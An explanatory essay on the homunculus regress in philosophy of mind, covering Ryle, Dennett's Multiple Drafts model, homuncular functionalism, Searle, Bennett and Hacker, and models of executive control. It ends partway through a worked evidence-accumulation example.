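# The homunculus regress and self-sustaining theories of consciousness

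## What is the homunculus regress, and why is it a problem?

The homunculus regress is an objection to a common way of explaining minds, in which a theorist explains how a person sees, understands or decides by positing an inner agent that already has that ability. Philosophers of mind call this agent a homunculus, Latin for "little man". In vision, the lens of the eye casts a small picture onto the retina, and nerves carry signals inward. If the person sees because something further inside looks at the result, then that inner observer also sees, and we have to explain how. Similarly, if a person acts sensibly because something inside weighs the options and issues the order, we have to explain how that inner agent decides. Each answer of this type raises the same question about another inner agent, without end.

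Hardly any theorist has believed in a literal little man, but the objection still has force because an account can depend on one without its author noticing. This is easiest to miss when the account sounds most scientific, as when a brain area "reads" a signal or an executive system "selects" an action. Such words can be harmless shorthand, but sometimes they are the only explanation the account offers.

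The debate distinguishes experience from access to information. Experience is what it is like for someone to see red or have a toothache. A person has access to a piece of information when she can use it to report, to reason or to guide her actions. An automatic door has crude access to the presence of a customer, but few people would say it experiences the customer. Philosophers disagree about whether rich enough access brings experience with it. The regress can start from either experience or access, so a theory might stop it for access and still leave experience unexplained.

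It also matters whether we are describing a person, who sees, decides and gets angry, or her parts, such as retinas that absorb light and neurons that fire. Keil's *Über den Homunkulus-Fehlschluß* ("On the homunculus fallacy", 2010) opens with a passage in which Aristotle already worries about confusing the two. Aristotle says that calling the soul angry is like saying that the soul weaves or builds a house, and that it is perhaps better to say that the human being learns or thinks by means of the soul.

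In neuroscience, feedforward processing means that signals make a single one-way pass, from the retina through one visual area after another. In recurrent processing, signals also return to the areas they came from, so later stages affect earlier ones. A recurrent network can have attractors, which are patterns of activity it returns to after a small disturbance, much as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A recurrent network has no obvious last stage, which is where one is tempted to place an observer in a feedforward chain.

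### Pictures, plans and theatres

Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that the lens of the eye projects a small, upside-down image of the world onto the retina. This raised the question of why we see things the right way up. Keil recounts that Kepler tormented himself looking for a second crossing of the light rays that would turn the image over again. René Descartes ended the search by cutting away the coats at the back of a real eye, setting it in a piece of card and looking in from behind, where he saw the inverted image himself.

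Descartes also saw this problem. In his *Optics* of 1637 he agreed that the picture resembles the things in front of the eye, but he denied that we see by means of the resemblance, since we would then need further eyes inside the brain to look at the picture. He held that the movements that make up the picture act on the brain mechanically, and that the soul has its impression as a result. This account needs no inner viewer. In 1649, however, he argued that soul and body meet in the pineal gland. We have two eyes and hence two images, and he thought the two must merge somewhere before they reach the soul, or they would present it with two objects instead of one. The pineal gland seemed the right place because it is not one of a pair. This argument brings back the inner viewer, because the images need to merge only if the soul looks at what reaches it.

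Keil's verdict on the upside-down image is that the puzzle never needed a solution. It arises only if something sees the image on the retina, and nothing does. He adds a point of physics. The retina reflects part of the light that falls on it and absorbs the rest. An eye doctor who looks in through an ophthalmoscope sees the reflected light, while the receptors respond only to the light they absorb. The picture that an onlooker can see therefore contributes nothing to sight. (The pattern of absorbed light does matter, but nothing looks at that either.)

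The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the argument its general form in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was attacking what he mockingly called "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine", the picture of a person as a body plus a hidden mind that steers it. One of his targets was the thesis that acting intelligently means first considering a rule or maxim about what to do and then putting it into practice, which he named the intellectualist legend. On this view, a chef recites the recipe to himself and then cooks.

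Ryle replies that a person can consider maxims well or badly. A hero about to swim out to a drowning man might think of a cooking recipe, which would be silly. If acting intelligently always required reflecting first, he would have to reflect on how best to reflect. Applying a maxim raises the same problem, because maxims are general and situations are particular. A soldier can endorse all of Clausewitz's strategic principles and still be a poor general. So if an act inherits its intelligence from an earlier act of planning, the planning has to inherit its own from an act of planning to plan, and so on.

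Ryle accepts that people plan, often at length. The regress refutes only the claim that *every* intelligent act owes its intelligence to a prior one. Sensible acts differ from silly ones, he writes, in "not their parentage but their procedure". Some process may well precede every intelligent act, as long as that process is not always a further exercise of intelligence. For example, a mechanism that brought the right maxim to mind without having to choose it intelligently would stop the regress.

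Ryle applies the same argument to the will. Many philosophers had held that a bodily movement is voluntary when a volition, an inner act of willing, causes it. Ryle asks whether volitions are themselves voluntary. If a man cannot help willing to pull a trigger, it is absurd to call his pulling it voluntary. If his willing is voluntary, it must come from a prior volition, and that from another, and so on. Defenders had suggested that volitions are not the sort of thing that can be voluntary or involuntary. Ryle replies that they would then seem not to be the sort of thing that can be virtuous or wicked either, which is a problem for moralists who wanted to assign praise and blame to volitions. Identifying the volition with an ordinary choice does not help, since a voluntary choice would need a prior choice to choose.

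Ryle makes a similar argument about perception. On the sense-datum theory, a person who glimpses a horse race has a visual sensation, which consists in apprehending a private patchwork of colours. Ryle objects that nobody can glimpse anything without having a sensation. If having a sensation is itself a kind of glimpsing, then glimpsing the patchwork requires a further sensation, and with it a further object to glimpse. He compares this to arguing that, because clothes consist of stitches, each stitch must be a tiny garment. A defender can reply that apprehending colour patches involves no sensation, but Ryle answers that this explains having sensations as not having any.

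He also applies the argument to consciousness of one's own mind. Suppose that every mental process is by definition something we are conscious of. Our consciousness of it is also a mental process, so we must be conscious of that too, and any thought has infinitely many "onion-skins". If instead the outermost layer goes unnoticed, being conscious can no longer define what is mental. (Some higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious when the subject suitably represents being in it, accept an unnoticed outer layer.) His argument against introspection does not involve an endless series. To introspect is to attend to one's own attending. People can perform only so many acts of attention at a time, so some introspections must go unintrospected, and we must know of those in some other way.

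In 1971 another Oxford philosopher, Anthony Kenny, introduced the phrase "homunculus fallacy" for "the reckless application of human-being predicates to insufficiently human-like objects". One of his examples was Descartes' soul encountering images in the pineal gland. Kenny's objection differs slightly from Ryle's. He argues that "sees" applies to people, so a theorist who says that a brain sees has misused the word, whether or not a regress follows. In Keil's reconstruction of the reasoning, the theorist explains a person's achievement as some activity inside the person, but the word for that activity literally applies only to whole persons. To justify using it, the theorist would have to assume something sufficiently person-like inside, and there is no such thing. The word therefore applies to nothing, and the explanation is only apparent.

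Keil also points out that it is unclear what counts as sufficiently person-like, and whether apes, infants who cannot yet speak, or sophisticated robots qualify. A critic can avoid this question by objecting to the regress instead of the vocabulary, because an explanation of seeing that assumes something inside that sees has not explained seeing. Gareth Evans defined the fallacy in this spirit, as an appeal to an inner situation that repeats the essential features of the situation it should explain. This version of the charge works only against someone who claims to be explaining something, so it does not apply to a man who merely says that his heart has decided.

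A scientist who defends talk of an inner viewer as only a metaphor withdraws the part of the metaphor that seemed to explain something. Keil replies to this defence with an old joke about how radio works. Imagine a dachshund so long that it reaches from Boston to New York, so that pulling its tail in Boston makes it bark in New York. Radio works the same way, but without the dachshund.

Daniel Dennett complained in 1969 that inner man-analogues succeed in "merely postponing the central problem". Two decades later, he and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne used the name Cartesian theatre for the place where an inner viewer would watch, a place in the brain where "it all comes together". On this picture, the brain would bring what the senses have discriminated into register there and present it for subjective judgment, and the order of events at that place would determine the order in which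 the person experiences them. On their own Multiple Drafts model, the brain events that discriminate different contents are scattered in space and time, and no privileged place determines what came first in experience. In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, a reply to their commentators, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) add that the idea of a deep centre often tempts even people who explicitly reject it.

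A place where signals converge starts the regress only if something has to watch what arrives there. The blog post *There is no place in the brain where it all comes together?* separates the functional claim that there is no inner theatre from the anatomical claim that there is no point of convergence, and reports that Dennett agreed in correspondence that the functional claim is the one that matters to him. If so, finding an area where all the senses meet would not bring the homunculus back. Finding that no such area exists would not rule it out either, since a theorist could still suppose that an equally mysterious observer watches many scattered places. A central controller, a single part that receives all the relevant information and issues the commands, does not require a homunculus either. A thermostat controls a boiler this way with no observer inside it.

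### The argument in numbered premises

For observing, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person sees a cup.
2. Whenever anything sees something, it does so because an agent inside it sees a picture of that thing.
3. The inner agent is always a new one: it is neither the agent whose seeing it explains nor any agent earlier in the series.
4. So the person contains an agent that sees, which contains another agent that sees, and so on without end.
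5. Each agent's seeing depends on the next agent's seeing, so the series nowhere contains an account of how anything comes to see.

For deciding, only the ability changes.

1. A person makes a sensible choice.
2. Whenever anything chooses sensibly, it does so because an agent inside it has already chosen sensibly what it should choose.
3. The inner agent is always a new one.
4. So behind the person's choice lies an endless series of agents, each of which has chosen sensibly before the one it directs.
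5. Each choice owes its good sense to an earlier one, so the series nowhere contains an account of how any choice comes to be sensible.

Maurin (2007), in *Infinite Regress*, borrows two terms from Claude Gratton. A regress needs a triggering statement, which starts the series, and a regress formula, a universal claim that applies again to its own results. In the homunculus regress, the triggering statements are that a person sees and that a person chooses, and almost nobody wants to give those up. The formula is the rule that an ability is always explained by the same ability in an inner agent. Each time we apply this rule, we get a new case to apply it to. Weaker claims do not produce a regress. "This person sees because something inside her sees" gives us one inner agent and stops, because the claim covers only that person. "Whenever anything sees, something inside it responds to light"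 also stops, because something can respond to light without seeing.

The demand for a new agent at each step follows almost directly from the meaning of "inside". If "inside" means being a proper part, then nothing is inside itself, and if the agent is inside the person, the person is not inside the agent. The word "already" has the same effect for choices, since no choice precedes itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* contains a parallel derivation for events and their causes, along with a complication that matters for the regress of choices. Infinitely many events can fit into two minutes if each gap is half as long as the one before. But the gaps then become arbitrarily short, and there is some reason to think that every change takes at least a certain minimum time. In brains the minimum is much longer, since a nerve cell takes about a millisecond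 to fire.

### When is a regress vicious?

An infinite regress is not in itself an objection to a theory. If it is true that snow is white, then it is true that it is true that snow is white, and so on forever. This gives infinitely many truths, which Maurin observes most people find quite innocent. The endless series of counting numbers is even less controversial. Philosophers call regresses like these benign (Maurin says "virtuous"). They call a regress vicious when it shows that a theory is false or leaves unexplained what the theory was meant to explain.

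According to Maurin, the two regresses differ in the direction of dependence. Snow's being white does not depend on any of the truths that follow from it. Each of those truths depends on the one before it, and ultimately on snow's being white. In the homunculus regress, each member depends on the next. The person sees only if the inner agent sees, and that agent sees only if the next one does, so the person's seeing depends on a last agent that does not exist.

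An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem. Anne needs sugar and borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain ends with someone who owned a bag, we know where Anne's sugar came from. If it never ends, Anne has gained a bag, nobody has lost one, and the sugar has come from nowhere. The homunculus theory likewise explains each viewer's sight by the sight of another viewer inside it, so it never explains where sight comes from.

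Philosophers disagree about whether dependence alone makes a regress vicious. Nolan, in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argues that regresses can be vicious for several different reasons, and that some fail only because they posit too many entities. Maurin replies that every regress, harmless or not, is infinite, so the number of entities cannot separate the two kinds. The homunculus regress looks bad on either view, because a skull has no room for infinitely many agents and a theory that posits them has far too many entities. But its main fault is that it does not explain how any homunculus sees. That would be true even if the brain had room for them all, or if a theorist posited exactly three observers and left the sight of the innermost one unexplained. The fault is present from the first homunculus, and the infinite series makes it easy to see. Maurin quotes Peter Geach making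 a similar point, that where philosophers blame a vicious regress, the trouble often arises at the first step.

Ricki Bliss and Graham Priest, whose views the encyclopedia entry discusses, point out that every member of an infinite chain does have an explanation, namely the next member. What has no explanation is why anything in the chain has the feature being explained at all. A defender of homunculi could likewise say that the person sees because the first observer does, the first because the second does, and so on. This is correct, but a theory of vision is supposed to explain how anything manages to see, and an infinite chain of observers doesn't explain that. So whether the regress is vicious depends on what the theorist set out to explain. Someone who asks only why Anna saw a duck rather than a rabbit in an ambiguous drawing may be content to hear that a stage in her visual system settled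 on the duck, without yet knowing how that stage works.

The philosopher Bob Hale's distinction between transmissive and non-transmissive explanations, which the same entry describes, makes this more precise. Suppose we explain why one thing has a feature by citing another thing that also has it. The explanation is transmissive if the second thing's having the feature is part of the explanation. For example, a proof from a necessary premise shows that its conclusion is necessary only because the premise is necessary, so we can't put off asking why the premise is necessary. In a non-transmissive explanation, the second thing's having the feature plays no part, so we may still ask why it has the feature, but the original explanation holds without an answer.

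Homunculus theories are transmissive because they introduce an inner agent for its ability to see or choose. This gives a rough test for the language of brain science. If someone says that a brain area "reads" a signal, we can replace the verb with a plain description, such as that the area responds differently to different signals. If the explanation still works, the homunculus was a figure of speech. Otherwise, the explanation depends on the area's ability to read, which itself needs explaining.

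### The possible exits

Hardly anyone denies that people see and choose, so escaping the regress has to involve revising or rejecting either the rule or the demand for a new agent at every step.

The most direct way to avoid the regress is to deny that there is an inner agent. Ryle holds that the person sees, knows and chooses, and that it is a mistake to say her mind does. He compares the mind to the British Constitution, which is not another institution alongside Parliament and the Civil Service, and which cannot go to the polls as Great Britain can. Without an inner agent, the regress never begins. But identifying the person as the one who sees does not explain how seeing comes about, so scientists still need an account of what goes on in her when she sees.

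Another option keeps inner agents but gives each a simpler ability than the one it helps to explain, until the last ones need no intelligence at all. This avoids the regress because no agent needs the same ability it helps to explain. Philosophers call the strategy homuncular functionalism, and its difficulty is keeping the agents that simple. Keil illustrates this with Sigmund Freud, who described the ego, the id and the superego as parties in a civil war. To wage one, they would need interests of their own, the capacity to obey or defy instructions and the power to decide, and it is hard to see how they could have all that without each having a psyche.

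A theorist can also stop the series by making an exception for a special level, where an observer or chooser has an ability that does not need the usual explanation. Ryle's opponents tried this with sensing that involves no sensation and with volitions that are neither voluntary nor involuntary. If Ryle is right, they avoided the regress in both cases by removing from the special level the feature it was meant to explain. Anyone who makes such an exception has to say how the last level differs from the others while keeping that feature.

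The remaining requirement is that each agent be new. If the series can return to an earlier member, it forms a loop and need not be infinite. A simple circle looks unpromising, because two agents cannot each see only because the other does, just as Anne and Breanna cannot get a bag of sugar by borrowing it from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such circles from explanations by a whole system. In the theory of knowledge, Laurence BonJour held that a system of beliefs is justified by its coherence, and that each belief is justified only as part of that system. By analogy, the ability to see or choose would belong to the organisation of the whole brain and not to any of its parts. Recurrent networks contain causal loops, in which the activity of one part affects another and is affected by it in turn. Whether such a loop can provide the explanation that a circle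 of borrowers cannot is a further question.

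## Can the inner agent be divided into simpler ones?

The regress assumes that whatever explains an ability must have that ability itself. In a 1961 chapter called "In Defence of Homunculi", the psychologist Fred Attneave rejected this assumption but kept the inner agent. He argued that a regress starts "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything", an argument that *Reductionism ad absurdum* (Nizami, 2017) sets out in order to attack. If some of the work of seeing happens outside the homunculus, the homunculus does less than the whole person. It could even contain a smaller homunculus, and that one another, as long as each had some functions that the next one lacked. Attneave added that every behaviour needs a neuron that "decides" whether to start it, based on what other cells are doing, so there might be as many homunculi as there are coherent patterns of behaviour.

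Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, illustrated the same idea with a deliberately silly theory of how we tie our shoes. A little man in the head keeps a library. When we want to tie our shoes, he fetches the volume on shoe-tying, reads "take the left free end of the shoelace in the left hand" and pushes a button marked with those words. A system of wheels and levers then makes the hand seize the lace. Fodor thought this was a better theory than it looks, because its explanatory power lies in the instructions, which specify how to tie a shoe. The little man is only "a representative pro tem", a stand-in for faculties that no psychologist could yet describe. The theorist can then divide up his job. Fodor imagines him calling a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, who supervises workers that search the input for traces of shoelace or flex the fingers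 of the left hand.

Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978) based its version of this division on artificial intelligence. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first splits the task among homunculi, subsystems that evaluate, remember, discriminate and oversee. The programmer then splits each homunculus into smaller and less clever ones, until they need only enough intelligence "to pick the larger of two numbers when directed to", which a machine can do. Dennett argued that if the finished program runs, we can be certain that no homunculus remains in it.

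The philosopher William Lycan named the strategy homuncular functionalism and described the inner agents as a team whose members are "individually more specialized and less talented" than the person. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, who rejects the strategy, sets out the conditions it imposes on an explanation:

1. The tasks of the parts differ from the ability of the whole.
2. Those tasks are simpler than that ability.
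3. The theorist repeats the division until the remaining tasks need no intelligence at all.

### A worked example

Suppose a person sees that a scrawled digit is a 7. The scrawl can be represented as an eight-by-eight grid of dark and light squares, and ten model digits can be stored on grids of the same size. One subsystem scores how well the scrawl fits each model, and another selects the model with the best score. Neither recognises digits. The scoring subsystem only checks whether each square of the scrawl matches the same square of the model, and adds one when it does. The selecting subsystem compares the first two scores, keeps the larger, compares that with the third, and so on, finishing after nine comparisons.

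That leaves the task of picking the larger of two numbers. If the scores are 52 and 47, their binary forms are 110100 and 101111. A few switches can compare the digits from left to right until two differ, and the number with the 1 in that place is the larger. Here that is the second place, where 52 has a 1 and 47 has a 0. No switch recognises a 7 or even handles a whole number, so we don't need to explain how a switch sees.

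The example also supports Dennett's claim that the more an earlier stage has interpreted a signal, the less sophisticated its next user has to be. Nizami objects that this puts the stupidest homunculi deepest in the brain, whereas physiologists generally think that processing becomes more sophisticated as signals travel inward. But both can be true. The ten scores carry more relevant information about the digit than any single square does, so the part that uses them can be almost trivial.

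This recogniser is crude: it would fail on a 7 written off-centre, and someone had to supply its ten models. Nizami quotes the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg, who says that in a computer all the interesting planning and interpreting happens in the mind of the programmer, so the programmer is the homunculus. The warning is fair, because dividing the agent into simpler ones explains how a system with those models recognises a digit, but not how a brain, which has no programmer, came to have anything like them. Evolution and learning are the obvious candidates.

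### Does the strategy assume the regress away?

Nizami argues that Attneave and Dennett succeed only by replacing the homunculus with something else. He defines a homunculus as having the same capabilities as its host, so an inner agent with fewer responsibilities is not a homunculus, and we still have to ask what performs the remaining functions. He adds that saying yes or no, the job of Dennett's dullest functionaries, is making a decision, which a whole human being does, and that neurons can't sit inside one another as nested homunculi do.

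The point about the definition is correct, but it does little to weaken Attneave and Dennett's position. They only had to show that seeing or choosing doesn't require a complete copy of a person, not that such a copy can be simple. In the digit example, other parts carry out the functions that the selector lacks. Nizami compares the nested scheme to an army division, in which platoons belong to companies on the organisational chart although the soldiers stand side by side on the parade ground. He thinks a chain of command can't replace the nested homunculi, because each one depends for its instructions on all the ones inside it. Attneave and Dennett deny that dependence, so the objection needs an argument that they are wrong.

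Nizami has a stronger case against theorists who divide the agent and then stop too early. He quotes the computer scientist Allen Newell, who complained in 1980 that many psychological models simply rename the homunculus the "executive". He also quotes the psychologists Stephen Monsell and Jon Driver, who wrote in 2000 that it remained to be seen whether the inner controller would turn out "merely fractionated or completely dissolved". Splitting the executive into a part that switches tasks and a part that suppresses distractions does not remove it if each part still has to judge when to intervene. Dennett's guarantee covers a program that someone has written and run, so it does not extend to the many models in psychology that are only diagrams.

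### Do the parts have to be simpler?

An inner agent with the person's own ability seems to explain nothing, which is why the strategy requires stupider ones. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, thought that whether such an agent explains anything depends on the question. If surgeons opened a man's head and found a clever little man at the controls, that would explain a great deal, including how the patient avoids walking into walls. This explanation is wildly false, but it could in principle explain why someone now sees the page in front of him. It couldn't explain what seeing is, since the little man sees too. Sober compares this to an animal that digests its food partly because parasites inside it digest food. The parasites may explain how the animal got its nourishment, but they don't explain what digestion is.

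Figdor goes further and denies that it is a fallacy to give a part the ability of the whole. Planets rotate, and so do the nuclei of their atoms. This isn't puzzling, because the equations of angular momentum determine what counts as rotating at any size. She argues that psychology is acquiring equations of this kind. Researchers have applied a model based on people's simple choices to fruit flies, and they could test it on a group of neurons too. If the neurons fit the model, then in her view they have the ability it describes, and a mechanism at that level explains how. She also doesn't think that scientists reject theories for making the parts too clever. Many psychologists gave up Freud's elaborate unconscious, but for other reasons.

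The planets are a weaker example than Figdor needs. A planet turns because the matter that formed it was already turning, and it would go on turning much as before if its nuclei stopped spinning. The small rotations do not explain the large one, so no regress arises. Sober's parasites are closer to the homunculus, because their digestion helps explain the animal's. We accept that explanation because biologists can describe how a parasite digests without appealing to a smaller parasite. Figdor likewise asks for a mechanism wherever the ability turns up. Her argument gives a good reason to drop the rule that every part must have a different and simpler task than the whole. She would also drop the unintelligent bottom level, but the mechanism of the lowest part that decides can't be another part that decides, or it would not be the lowest.

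### Does a computation need someone to interpret it?

The digit recogniser ends in switches that handle 0s and 1s, and Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, denies that this is a safe place to stop. On the usual definition, which goes back to Alan Turing, a thing is a digital computer if we can treat its states as 0s and 1s and its changes as the steps of a program. The material doesn't matter, and Searle cites writers who allow computers made of water pipes, trained pigeons, or cats, mice and cheese. He notes that nobody says this about carburettors, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. He argues that if being a computer depends only on how we can label the states, then the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it has the same structure as the program.

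Searle allows that a stricter definition, requiring the right causal relations among the states, could probably rule out the wall, but he thinks a deeper problem remains. An object has its mass whatever anyone thinks, but a voltage is a 1 only for someone who treats it as a 1. With an office computer, that someone is the user. A brain has no user, so a theorist who says that it computes is tacitly putting one in the head. Searle wrote in an exchange in The New York Review of Books that to do this is "to commit a homunculus fallacy". Dividing the work doesn't help, in his view, because even at the lowest level somebody has to treat the physical states as symbols.

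A homuncular functionalist can answer by describing the lowest parts in terms of what they cause. A pair of kitchen scales tips towards the heavier pan whether or not anyone reads it as comparing two numbers. If the selector's circuit works like the scales, the higher score determines what happens next, and eventually the person says "seven" without any part of the system having to read anything. Searle could reply that this is an explanation in terms of physics, to which the word "computation" adds nothing. That may be so, but the strategy only needed parts that work without an intelligent user. However, someone who gives this answer can no longer appeal to the 0s and 1s to say what the brain's states are about. The answer also does not address Searle's Chinese room argument, that a person could follow rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding Chinese.

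### Do psychological words apply to parts of a person?

Homuncular functionalists describe brain parts as "remembering", "evaluating" and "choosing". In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker took up Kenny's complaint about such words and argued that these words apply only to whole animals. They called the mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the logic of parts and wholes. In their view, the claim that a brain thinks is nonsense rather than false. They follow Wittgenstein, who wrote that we can say only of a human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees or is blind, is conscious or unconscious.

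Glock (2020), in *Minds, Brains, and Capacities*, defends the objection in a revised form. He doesn't think that it is really about parts and wholes. We can say that Mary's hand hurts, and Bennett and Hacker make the same complaint about computers, which are not parts of animals. He reconstructs the argument like this:

1. A psychological word applies meaningfully to a thing only if the thing can satisfy the criteria for the word.
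2. The criteria are human behaviour, or behaviour that resembles it.
3. So the word applies meaningfully only to things that can behave in a human-like way.
4. Neither the brain nor any part of it can do this.
5. So psychological words do not apply meaningfully to the brain or its parts.

Glock accepts that people can be in pain without showing it. His claim about criteria is only that "pain" would not mean what it does if no behaviour counted as showing pain.

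Dennett thinks brain parts behave enough like people for us to say that they "sort of" believe things, as a small child can sort of believe that her daddy is a doctor without fully understanding what a doctor is. Glock replies that the child meets some of the criteria for that belief and all the criteria for simpler ones, such as that there is a toy car in the room. He says neurons meet none, because they do not act on beliefs and desires or reconsider when someone raises an objection. He also asks what "sort of" means. If Dennett explains it with more psychological words, those need explaining too. If he means that brain processes help to cause a person's thinking, the claim is clear, but the psychological word is just shorthand.

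Dennett could accept the shorthand and lose very little, because we can describe every part of the digit recogniser without psychological words and the regress still ends. He would have to give up the idea that the intermediate parts have a small share of mind. Glock doesn't deny that brains help to explain thinking. He rejects Bennett and Hacker's claim that the brain is not the organ of thought, since "my brain isn't working properly today" is as literal as the same remark about a stomach. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) defends Dennett by separating his talk of beliefs and desires, which describes what the whole system does, from his talk of subsystems, which explains how the system does it.

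Glock also replies to Figdor that planets fit Kepler's laws without deliberately following them, so a group of neurons could fit the equations for a decision without deciding anything. He warns that if similar mathematical form were enough, we could credit any physical thing with a mind. They disagree about whether new science can extend the meaning of a word like "decide", or whether using it for neurons is just talking about something else.

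### Competing neurons

Dennett has since changed his mind about what the parts are like. In *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008), he still calls his old account "basically right", but he regrets the words "committee" and "machine". Committees and computers both have clear lines of reporting. In a computer, every circuit gets electricity however well it performs, and a scheduler hands out processing time in an orderly queue. He now thinks that neurons have to compete for the energy and raw materials they need to thrive, and that those that network more effectively win. In his account, dopamine, serotonin and other chemicals act as currencies with which neurons in effect buy influence in their networks.

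Dennett says he had stopped the regress of homunculi "at least one step too early". A neuron does more than an obedient clerk would, although he sees no reason to call it conscious in any rich sense. If single neurons are conscious, he says, so is athlete's foot. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he put the mindless bottom level inside the neuron, among the proteins and tiny tubes that move materials about, so the regress still ends, but at a slightly lower level.

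Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, think that the change causes more trouble than Dennett recognises. A psychologist working from the top down divides memory into, say, a part that encodes and a part that retrieves. A neuroscientist working from the bottom up may find that a certain network predicts whether some property P is present, but P may not appear in the psychologist's account of memory. On the old view, the two accounts would meet at the simple neuron. But if neurons have aims of their own, in Dennett's modest sense, the categories that best describe their behaviour may not match any part of the psychologist's account. Many neuroscientists design experiments to find the encoder or the retriever in the brain, and they would then have trouble saying what the activity they measure is for.

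Property P is hypothetical, so for now the worry is about what neuroscientists might find. Such a finding wouldn't bring the homunculus back, since a network can predict P mechanically whether or not P appears in anyone's flow chart. But it would undermine the further assumption that the brain divides labour in the same way as a scheme that works on paper, like the one in the digit example.

### No final showing

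After dividing the work among many parts, a theorist may still want to collect the results in one place, where the person becomes aware of them. Dennett and Kinsbourne built the multiple drafts model to resist this. They argue that a conscious subsystem at the centre would either remain a mystery or break down into further subsystems that repeat work the rest of the brain has already done. On their model, the brain needs to make a discrimination only once. When a circuit in the visual system has registered that a spot is moving from left to right, no later part has to detect the motion again. The result can go wherever it is useful, as long as it arrives in time to guide behaviour. Other processes keep revising what the brain has registered, so asking the person about it at different moments produces different reports, none of which is definitive.

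Without a central place where order of arrival settles which event came first, the brain has to work out the order in some other way. Dennett and Kinsbourne compare it to the British Empire in 1815, when a battle took place at New Orleans fifteen days after a truce was signed in Belgium. A commander in Calcutta might hear about the battle first, but he could work out the true order from the dates on the letters. Brains don't date their signals, so Dennett and Kinsbourne suggest that they use something more like a film editor's method of fitting a soundtrack to the pictures. The editor slides one along the other until the bangs and slaps line up, which is possible even without understanding the film's language.

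Their main example is an illusion of movement. If two spots a short distance apart light up briefly in quick succession, people see one spot moving. The psychologists Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau (1976) made the first spot red and the second green. People reported that the spot changed abruptly from red to green about halfway across, and they could use a pointer to show where. But the green light hadn't yet come on when the spot seemed to turn green, so the brain must have produced the illusion after registering the second flash.

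Dennett and Kinsbourne describe two ways in which this could happen. On what they call the Stalinesque account, after Stalin's show trials, the brain holds back the first flash, adds the missing movement, and only then makes the whole sequence conscious. On the Orwellian account, after the rewriting of history in *1984*, the person is briefly conscious of two stationary spots, and the brain then replaces the memory with one of a moving spot. The two accounts predict the same reports, and the person can't tell from the inside which is true. Asking people to press a button as soon as they experience the red spot wouldn't settle the question either. The flashes began 200 milliseconds apart, and Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that people would press without waiting for the second. That would seem to favour the Orwellian account, but a Stalinesque theorist can say that the press was an unconscious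 reaction to the red light. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the difference between the accounts is "a difference that makes no difference".

Dennett and Kinsbourne think the question has no answer only within a fraction of a second, while the brain is still working out what happened. If on Monday someone gave you a false memory of meeting a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, you did not experience her on Sunday. A critic can reply that one of the two accounts may be true even if no evidence could ever show which. Dennett and Kinsbourne would agree if the brain had a line that a content crosses when it becomes conscious, because the red spot would then have crossed it either with or without the movement. They deny that there is such a line. The illusion can't show that they are right, since both accounts fit it equally well. Their case rests on the argument that once each part of the brain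 has done its own discriminating, the brain has no use for such a line.

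## How can a choice be made if no one inside makes it?

Even if nothing at the centre of the brain watches the results of perception, something must determine how the person acts on them. Psychologists long attributed this to a "central executive", a general-purpose controller that takes over when habit is not enough, as when a driver has to brake for a pedestrian. Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014), in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, describe the early versions of this idea as a single homunculus who pulls levers to regulate the systems below. By about 2000, they write, many psychologists found this untenable, because such theories may explain what the executive controls but not how it does so. Monsell and Driver, whose slogan was "Let a hundred idiots flourish!", wanted to replace the executive with many very simple processes.

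Researchers divided the executive into functions such as switching, updating and inhibition, but Verbruggen and colleagues think this mostly produced more homunculi. If a psychologist says a woman is good at stopping because she has strong "inhibition", and his only evidence for the inhibition is that she stops well, he has renamed her ability without explaining it.

Their example is the stop-signal task. Participants press a button as fast as they can when a shape appears, but on a minority of trials a tone tells them to hold back. Researchers use the results to estimate how long stopping takes, and most treat the estimate as the duration of an inhibition process. But to stop, a person also has to notice the tone and select the response of stopping, so someone who stops slowly may just be slow to notice. Verbruggen and colleagues include some of their own earlier work in this criticism.

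Van Gils, Sommers and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* that Monsell and Driver made two objections, that nobody had explained how neural tissue carries out executive control and that a central controller is hard to reconcile with a brain in which many areas take part in control. Only the first problem leads to the homunculus regress, since a central controller can be as mindless as a thermostat.

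### Two populations and a threshold

Verbruggen and colleagues propose that controlling an action involves detecting a signal, selecting a response and executing it. They model detection and selection as processes in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. In their example, a person sees a carrot and a packet of crisps. Evidence for eating each one builds up separately, and the person eats the snack whose evidence reaches the threshold first.

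In many models the two populations of neurons also inhibit each other. Suppose that at each step, each population's activity rises by its new evidence and falls by a fifth of the other population's activity. The threshold is 20, and the evidence is noisy but favours the carrot on average.

| Step | Evidence for carrot | Evidence for crisps | Carrot activity | Crisps activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
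| 1 | 3 | 6 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 12.9 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 15.8 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 20.5 | 13.6 |

The crisps are ahead for two steps because the early evidence happens to favour them. The carrot then overtakes and crosses the threshold at step 6. If we subtract one population's rule from the other's, we get:

new lead = 1.2 × old lead + difference in new evidence

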